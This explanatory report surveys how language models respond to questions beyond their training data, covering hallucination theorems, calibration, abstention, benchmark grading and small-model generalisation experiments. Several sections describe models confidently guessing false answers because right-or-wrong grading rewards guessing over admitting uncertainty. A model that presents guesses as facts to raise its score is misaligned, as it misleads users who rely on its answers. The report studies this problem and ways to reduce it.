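# How language models handle questions beyond their training data

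## What it means for a question to lie outside the training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous collections of text. People ask them about almost anything, including subjects that the text barely covered and questions that have no answer. A model sometimes replies that it does not know, sometimes confidently states something false, and sometimes gives a correct answer that no training text spelled out.

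### From text to probabilities

In the narrow technical sense, a language model is a system that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, use the opening "So long and thanks for". A neural network, which is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, turns this opening into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

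$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of token $k$. An earlier draft of the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

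This procedure produces an output for any input. The exponential of any number is above zero, so every token receives some probability; *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls such a distribution "dense". Popular variants discard the least likely tokens before the draw, but they rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, so the model still produces a token. The formula has no term for lacking a basis for an answer. "I don't know" is itself a string of tokens, and a model produces it only if training has made those tokens likely. Because the draw is random, the same question can also get a different answer when asked again.

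### Pretraining and post-training

Developers set the weights in two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the web, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more likely. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the text continues with "all", the penalty is about 0.8 if the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. The penalty measures how closely the model's predictions match the text. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that the text has no labels marking which statements are true.

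The ability to answer questions comes from the same process. After the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", the next tokens are likely to be "Charles" and then "Darwin", because the web has many lists of questions with answers and many pages about Darwin. Jurafsky and Martin add that the training data need not include that exact question. Other questions about authors, together with texts about Darwin, could be enough. Even an everyday answer can therefore go slightly beyond the training text.

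A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. When researchers told an early one to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with a similar request, about the theory of gravity. In post-training, developers address this by training the model first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses labeled with the one that people or other models preferred, and finally on problems, often mathematical, whose answers a computer can check. The last stage produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

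Post-training also affects when a model admits ignorance. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a preference pair for a question about what malaria is. The preferred response quotes a health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That preference is sensible for malaria, but a model needs other examples to learn when "I don't know" is the better answer, and most tests of models give no credit for that answer.

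### Four kinds of hard question

A question about an obscure fact has a correct answer, but few texts mention it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; his birthday is in autumn. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts give it, but most facts are more like Kalai's birthday. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web text as so skewed that most of the knowledge in it appears only rarely.

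An unanswerable question has no correct answer given the available information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such questions, gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Other unanswerable questions rest on a false premise or concern something no surviving evidence could settle, such as what a particular medieval farmer ate on a particular day.

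A familiar task can also arrive in an unfamiliar form. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added spelling mistakes to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. With one wrong character in 5% of the words, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the mistakes. Some of the loss may come from misspelled key terms that changed the question. The rest is hard to attribute to missing knowledge, since the questions required the same facts as before.

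The remaining kind of question outside the training data is a problem that nobody has solved. Fermat's Last Theorem was open for more than three centuries until Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. Before then, no text contained a proof, although one could be worked out mathematically.

Of these, only the unanswerable question always calls for the model to abstain, that is, to decline to give a definite answer. Any definite dose for the unweighed dog would be a guess, so the model should ask for the weight. Kalai's birthday has a right answer, which a model may have learned or may be able to look up, so whether it should abstain depends on the model and its tools. The misspelled exam question has the same answer as the correctly spelled one. For an open problem, a model can reasonably reply that nobody knows, though a correct proof would be better. Kirichenko and colleagues count questions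 without an agreed answer among those that call for abstention, which suits a chatbot asked for a settled fact better than it suits a mathematician's assistant.

Their collection also includes questions about events after the model's training. A model that can search the web may find the answers, so whether a question is unanswerable depends on what the model can consult as well as on what it learned.

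### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to pin down

Machine learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would produce it rarely or never. The training distribution is the range of texts and tasks that a model was trained on, together with how often each kind occurred. For a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs, a photograph of a ship is clearly OOD.

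Few questions lie clearly outside a language model's training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, and according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), such a broad mixture makes many subjects less unusual than they look. A model can then appear robust merely because a test resembles its training text. But *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) acknowledges that training and test sets arguably always differ, and that the distance between them is often hard to quantify. It is therefore better to treat being out of distribution as a matter of degree. A low-probability query is one whose wording, task or correct answer is rare in the training data but not absent from it.

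Developers' secrecy makes it hard to judge how far a question lies outside the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of developers' openness, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most opaque about their training data and computing power. The European Union and California now require summaries of training data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). In March 2026, however, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Even a summary would only outline the sources, so it could hardly show whether they included a particular question.

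Even when a model's training data is public, it is hard to tell whether a question lies outside it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text for "semantic duplicates", which are items worded differently from a test question but similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one test question asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a program that does this under another name and by another method. They found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of those from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. They found none for MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning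 puzzles, so some tests may be outside the training data, but they did not search the other 99% of the pretraining text.

An outsider also can't reliably tell from a model's behaviour what it has seen. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) limited its main experiments to models with public training data for this reason, citing findings that the usual detection methods often do no better than chance. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that clearly separated seen from unseen datasets. It shows a model a few examples from a dataset and checks whether the model's predictions on the rest become more confident, as they typically do for unseen data, or less confident, as they may for memorised data. But the method classifies whole datasets, and a question from an unseen dataset can still closely resemble something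 elsewhere in the training data.

Researchers therefore use indirect measures, such as how rarely a fact appears in the training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention the people, places or things in both a question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. This method requires open training data, and a document can mention two names without stating the fact that links them.

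Another substitute is to ask about a made-up person, animal or medicine. No text can have described it, but the only good response is to say that it is unfamiliar, so the test cannot show whether a model would correctly answer a question its training data doesn't cover. Questions about events after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, do have right answers. However, they stop working as tests once newer models train on the news, and many new events resemble old ones closely enough for a model to guess the answer.

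The cleanest way to know whether an input lies outside the training data is to train a small model on data that researchers know completely. Suresh and colleagues trained a model with 25 million weights on simple children's stories, which another model had written and which should contain no spelling mistakes. A misspelled story was therefore almost certainly outside its training distribution, and the researchers could vary how far outside by changing the share of misspelled words. The drawback is that the model is far smaller than the ones people use.

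### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

In this report, a hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as true. Some researchers instead use the word for any output not supported by the training data or the prompt, which would include a lucky guess.

Definitions of abstention also vary. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a model's refusal to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also count responses that express uncertainty or point out what is missing from the question. This broader definition better fits the question about the dog's dose. Declining a dangerous request is different because the model may well have the answer.

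Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. It is calibrated if 45 of the first half and 30 of the second are right, for a total of 75. A model that gave all 100 answers with 90% confidence and got 75 right would be overconfident by 15 percentage points. One that gave them all with 75% confidence and got 75 right would be calibrated, but its confidence levels would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

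A model can use calibrated confidence to decide when to abstain, provided that the confidence varies from question to question. If the model with 90% and 60% answers abstained below 70%, it would avoid 20 errors but lose 30 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error would be. The confidence can come from token probabilities or from a figure the model states when asked, and *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes between the two.

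The evidence covers both whether a model recognises that a question is beyond its knowledge and, separately, whether it gets the answer right anyway. "Recognises" here means that the model's output, or something inside the network, differs between questions it can answer and questions it cannot. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The two models got almost the same share of all questions right, but when the newer model did answer, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for the older one.

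Recognising a limit can take very little ability. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has no Māori can simply answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model that has some Māori has to work out how far to trust its answer. A model can also answer an unusual question correctly without recognising that it is unusual. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. Researchers disagree over whether to call such successes interpolation, the blending of nearby training cases, or something more. It is also uncertain whether the question was out of distribution. Kalai and colleagues think its rarity may have contributed to the errors, but because reasoning models count the letters correctly, they suspect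 the larger factor was that DeepSeek-V3 is a poor model for this task. One obstacle is that the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as single letters, and spelling the word out overcomes this.

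## Theorems on guessing, and on networks far from their data

Even a model trained only on true statements can produce false ones, and under some assumptions one can calculate how often it must. Kalai and Vempala (2023) did this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for facts that follow no pattern. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should treat this sentence as plausible. But a program that makes up such sentences will nearly always make up false ones, because possible lunches vastly outnumber the ones people actually ate.

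Kalai and Vempala call a statement a factoid if nothing else in the training data helps to decide whether it is true or false. The inequality 572 < 120,523 is not a factoid, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

The assumptions favor the model. The world never changes, the training documents are independent draws from one source, and each contains at most one factoid, which is always true. The model generates text like its training text, without being given a question.

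The theorem concerns calibrated models. Calibration here is about how often a model generates factoids, rather than the usual sense of how confident it is in its answers. If a model is calibrated, the factoids that it generates with a probability of one in a million each also occur in real text with an average frequency of one in a million, and the same holds for every other probability. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards matching the frequencies in the text.

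Suppose that 20% of the factoids in fresh text from the same source would be absent from the training data. At least about 20% of a calibrated model's output must then consist of such factoids. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of this output is false.

A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates how much is missing from the training data. The estimate is the number of items that appear exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds and five of them belong to species that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%.

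This follows from a short calculation. An item that makes up a share $p$ of the source has probability $(1-p)^n$ of never appearing in $n$ draws, so it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected missing share. It appears exactly once with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, and dividing by $n$ gives $p(1-p)^{n-1}$. The two expressions differ only by a factor of $1-p$, which is close to one for a rare item.

Kalai and Vempala call the estimate the monofact rate, $\widehat{MF}$. Their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

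$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The last two terms are usually small. With a billion possible false factoids for every true one, the first is 0.0000003, and with a million training documents, the second is 0.007. So if half of all reports about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should be wrong about roughly half of the lunches it reports.

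The bound assumes regularity, meaning that once the training data is known, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true. In practice, some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala allow for some irregularity with an extra factor, but the bound becomes useless if too many people are predictable.

The theorem also doesn't explain why models invent references to articles, a well-known kind of hallucination. A real article is usually listed in many places, such as its author's web page, CVs and several indexes, so few references should be missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala conclude that inventing them is not statistically necessary. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since a network has to store a great deal besides titles.

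### From generating statements to judging them

The 2023 theorem does not include questions or allow the answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025. Their proof compares generating text with an easier task, Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier must decide whether a plausible text is valid or an error. Half of the test items are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random.

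Any language model can serve as such a classifier. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ their sizes. The classifier accepts a text if the model would generate it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it gets wrong, then the share of errors in the text the model generates is

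$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at a single point. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake. An error it accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates that error with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up a share $b$ of the training distribution, and so $b/2$ of the test. At least $b-\delta$ of the model's output must then lie below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.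 The rest are errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

As an example, suppose the training data doesn't contain a certain person's birthday, people in the training distribution always answer this question with the right date, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. For questions, one counts the valid responses and errors for each question separately. Here there are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so the first correction is 2/364, or 0.55%. Each date gets probability 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It classifies the wrong dates correctly and the true date incorrectly, so its misclassification rate is one half. No response exceeds the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. By the bound, at least 99.45% of the model's answers are wrong. The actual figure is 364/365, or 99.73%.

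If the model instead always replies "I don't know", it makes no errors. Its misclassification rate is still one half, because it gives the true date zero probability. But "I don't know" has probability 1 under the model and 0 under the training distribution, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

A system that abstains more than its training text did therefore escapes the theorem by becoming miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. It can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense, for instance by giving any particular date a confidence of 1/365. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper published in *Nature*, uses the theorem's sense when it states that a model trained to avoid hallucination should be poorly calibrated.

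Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some common factor and then rescaling the total to one would improve the model's predictions of its training distribution. An algorithm that had finished optimising would already have made this change. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

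### The singleton rate

For many arbitrary facts at once, the role of the monofact rate passes to the singleton rate, written $\text{sr}$. This is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples, with replies of "I don't know" left out of the count of answers. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks independently of all the others. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm then produces a model with

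$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, taken from the question that has the fewest. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on a neat observation. Training cannot depend on the answer to a question that the training data never answered. One may therefore imagine that chance picks this answer only after training has finished, and then no classifier can do better than a coin toss on it.

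Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact bound is lower, by an amount that depends on how much training data there is. For a perfectly calibrated model and 100 million training examples, it is 20% minus corrections of 0.55 and 1.46 percentage points, or about 18%. For a million examples, the second correction rises to 11.8 points and the bound falls below 8%.

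The 20% is a share of training examples, so well-known people count many times. Suppose that 100 examples consist of 20 birthdays mentioned once and ten celebrities' birthdays mentioned eight times each. The singleton rate is 20%, although two thirds of the people appear only once. This rate estimates how often the next question will be about someone the training data never mentioned. The theorem doesn't imply that a model will get the 20 birthdays wrong, since it may have memorised them.

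The bound is also nearly as high as it could be. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise guesses at random among all possible answers. If the training data has 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the algorithm's error rate is at most about 20.1%.

The same reduction covers errors not caused by missing facts. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. Such a model cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of" if the pronoun that settles it came earlier in the sentence. If both versions are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

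Kalai and colleagues give much less attention to unfamiliar questions. The theorem assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training data. They expect more errors where this is not so, but offer no separate bound for such cases. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. This may be rare in training data, which probably has more versions of the familiar riddle, and some models may answer it wrongly.

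### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but it often fails to, and in the second half of the 2025 paper Kalai and colleagues blame the way people grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores zero. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, might give it less credit than an answer containing false statements.

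A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)L$$

if it answers. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, one sets this expression to zero at $p=t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

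For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version gives 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) A model that is 80% sure of its answer gains 0.2 points on average by giving it, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. Thresholds of 50% and 90% give penalties of 1 and 9. Awarding 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive as the penalty of 3.

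Several national exams use or have used penalties of this kind. For language models, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself and adding it to well-known tests, instead of creating more specialised tests of hallucination. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and answer more cautiously when the penalty is high. Developers can also use the resulting scores as a reward in training.

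Kalai and colleagues tested the effect on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They added a basic safeguard to four models, in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised every model's score.

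| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with stated penalty, without safeguard | Score with stated penalty, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

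A stated rule for when to answer can also draw more correct answers from a model that often abstains. In the ordinary version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions and abstained on 63.2%, while the older o4-mini was right on 20.6%. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% and was right on 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%.

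The argument about incentives is sound within its limits, since abstaining never scores better than guessing under right-or-wrong grading. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the hallucination in current models comes from this, because it compared ways of scoring finished models and did not train any. GPT-5-mini is evidence that a developer will sometimes accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors.

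Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the practical objection that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask everyday questions. A model would have to infer how much an error matters, which varies greatly. Inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than overstating how much weight an elevator can carry.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) went further in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, arguing that no language model can avoid hallucination. They treated models as computable functions and used a result from the theory of computation to show that, for any list of models a program can enumerate, one can construct a task on which all of them fail. But they counted any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, so an admission of ignorance would also count.

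Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. As a counterexample, they describe a system that answers questions using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would not hallucinate, but it would be far less useful than a chatbot. In their summary for OpenAI, they add that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer, so a model must sometimes abstain to avoid hallucinating. Web search reduces errors but doesn't solve the problem, because when a search fails, right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing.

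Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, raise a different criticism, about the role of calibration. They found that a model cannot avoid hallucination simply by being uncalibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, almost all of these new statements are false, whether or not the model is calibrated. For example, if at most one in a million of the unseen statements is true, then with a probability of at least 99%, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false.

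Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the size of the training corpus. One of the earlier bounds, which rests on fewer assumptions, weakens as the corpus grows, so it might seem that enough data might eliminate hallucination. More data can leave fewer facts missing from the corpus, but a model that keeps producing statements it hasn't seen will still get most of them wrong.

Taken literally, this would rule out any reliable answer beyond the training data, even a sum that doesn't appear there. It follows from the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption fails wherever a rule, a calculation or a proof can separate true statements from false ones. The calculator in Kalai and colleagues' example constantly produces new answers without making mistakes. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether outputs are correct could reduce hallucination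 even while a model keeps producing new statements.

They also ran a small experiment with models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. Models that produced more new texts also produced more texts that judges rejected. However, the judges assessed whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true.

The theorems are strongest for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and for base models. They bound the average error rate over many questions but do not identify which ones a model will get wrong. Errors in the training text, several ways to state the same fact, and unfamiliar questions would tend to make a base model do worse than the bound. Patterns in the facts or permission to abstain would let it do better.

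### Inputs far from the training data

An older line of theory covers out-of-distribution inputs, which these theorems do not. Most of it concerns classifiers, such as networks that label photographs, and its results are mixed.

*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) studies networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input.

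Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by an ever larger number $\alpha$. The result moves away from the origin in a straight line, crosses a limited number of boundaries and eventually stays in one region. From there on, the score of each class $k$ has the form

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Unless two classes have the same slope, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax turns this gap into confidence. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The network thus becomes almost certain about inputs that resemble nothing it has seen.

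Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be unsure about both random noise and noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. This reduced confidence on many unfamiliar images, but the theorem still applies to the resulting networks far enough from the training data.

The proof doesn't apply directly to language models. Their inputs are sequences from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be multiplied by ever larger numbers as the proof requires. Most current models also rescale their internal signals at every layer, which prevents the scores from growing without limit. But in language models too, softmax reflects how far apart the scores are, and a large gap need not mean that the training data contained anything relevant.

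Experiments with less extreme inputs found nearly the opposite behaviour. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) moved inputs gradually away from the training distribution, for example by corrupting photographs. Across eight datasets and several kinds of network, including transformers (the type behind language models), predictions often drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input. For ten equally common classes, that answer is a probability of 10% for each. For a network that estimates people's ages, it is roughly the average age in the training data.

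Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the network's learned features poorly and so produce weaker signals inside it. The biases, which are constants that each layer adds, then dominate the output. This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, whereas a corrupted photograph has about the same range of brightness as a clear one.

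Training can make the constant answer a cautious one. Suppose a classifier with ten equally common classes may also abstain, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 3. Guessing without seeing the input would score −2.6 on average, so the best constant answer is to abstain. Kang and colleagues used this idea to build systems that abstained more often as their inputs became less familiar.

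The outlook is less comforting for a language model, whose best prediction of the next token without seeing the preceding text is how often each token occurs. That favours common words and punctuation and has no connection with "I don't know". If the drift carried over to whole answers, a model trained on questions that were always answered with a date would presumably fall back on a plausible date. It would default to caution only if post-training had made caution the typical response to such questions. This is an inference from the results on classifiers; Kang and colleagues did not prove it for chatbots.

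Detecting out-of-distribution inputs first might avoid the problem. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible in principle. The learner is trained only on ordinary, labelled examples. At test time, an unknown share of the inputs comes from another distribution, about which the learner has no information. It must label the ordinary inputs correctly and flag the others. Detection counts as learnable if, with enough training data, the learner comes arbitrarily close to the best result available to its family of models, whatever the other distribution is.

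Without further restrictions, a learner trained only on ordinary inputs cannot learn to detect inputs from outside their distribution. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either distribution. Suppose an input makes up 10% of ordinary inputs and 20% of outside inputs. If one test input in ten comes from outside, the learner should treat this input as ordinary, because its ordinary cases outnumber its outside cases by 9 to 2. If half of the test inputs come from outside, the learner should flag it, because its outside cases are now twice as common. Ordinary training examples don't show what proportion of test inputs will come from outside.

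Removing the overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, because the family of models may be too limited to draw the necessary boundary. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be learnable under narrower conditions, for example when there are finitely many possible inputs, the two distributions never overlap, and the models are flexible enough to separate any group of inputs from the rest.

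A language model with a limited context length has finitely many possible inputs, but so many that a guarantee about unlimited training data is of little practical use. Developers can also include unanswerable questions in post-training, which goes beyond the theorem's setting. The impossibility result then no longer applies as stated, although no set of examples can cover everything users might ask.

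Overlap is still a problem for language models, but in another form. A question about Einstein's birthday and one about a private person's birthday can have the same wording apart from the name, and both are ordinary questions, but the model may have learned only Einstein's. Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs might accept both questions, and it might flag a sum of two very long numbers that the model could work out correctly.

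## Small models trained from scratch on known data

Researchers who train a small model only on data they generated themselves know exactly what lies outside its training distribution. They can also remove one kind of example, leave everything else unchanged and test the model on what they removed.

Many of these experiments test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle a new combination of parts that each appeared in training. Results range from complete failure to almost perfect accuracy.

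### Rotating and shifting letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, replaced language with strings of letters. Their test environment, DataAlchemy, has two main operations. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

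A typical task consists of a string and the labels of two operations, which the model must carry out in order. Given APPL and the labels for rotation and shift, it should write the intermediate result NCCY and then the answer CCYN. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch on these tasks, and counted a response as an exact match only if every step and the answer were correct.

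| Test | Operations in training | Operations in the test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operations | rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% |
| New combination | rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 0.01% |
| One new operation | rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% |
| Only new operations | rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 0% |

The two results of 0% are weak evidence about reasoning, because a model that has never seen the label for the shift cannot work out what it means, and neither could a person. The best response would be to say that the label is unfamiliar.

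The new combination is a fairer test because the model had practised both operations. It got the intermediate step right every time but almost always got the final answer wrong. In a similar case, Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on rotation followed by a shift, then told it to rotate HUSP twice, moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet each time. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first rotation, but then wrote the label for the shift and answered HFCU. The correct answer was HUSP, because the second rotation reverses the first.

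Models trained only on rotation followed by a shift got every final answer right when asked to shift first, but got every intermediate step wrong. They had used the order they knew, and their answers were still right because both orders give the same result. For example, APPL becomes CCYN either way.

Even the 0.01% of answers that were correct were right by coincidence. Rotation and shift both turn ANAN into NANA, so a model that applies the wrong one still gets the right answer. The two operations give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%. When Zhao and colleagues excluded such strings, no correct answers remained.

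A third operation, which reverses the string, gave a slightly better result. Models trained on the other three combinations of shift and reversal got 9% of answers right when they had to reverse a string twice. Coincidence explains part of this too. Shifting a four-letter string gives the same result as reversing it if its second and fourth letters match, which happens in one string in 26, or 3.8%.

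Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings got nothing right on strings of two, three, five or six letters. When asked to rotate and shift IGLLQ, one model gave the four-letter answer TYYV instead of TYYDV. Results improved when training texts were grouped together and cut at varying points, which exposed the models to more than one length.

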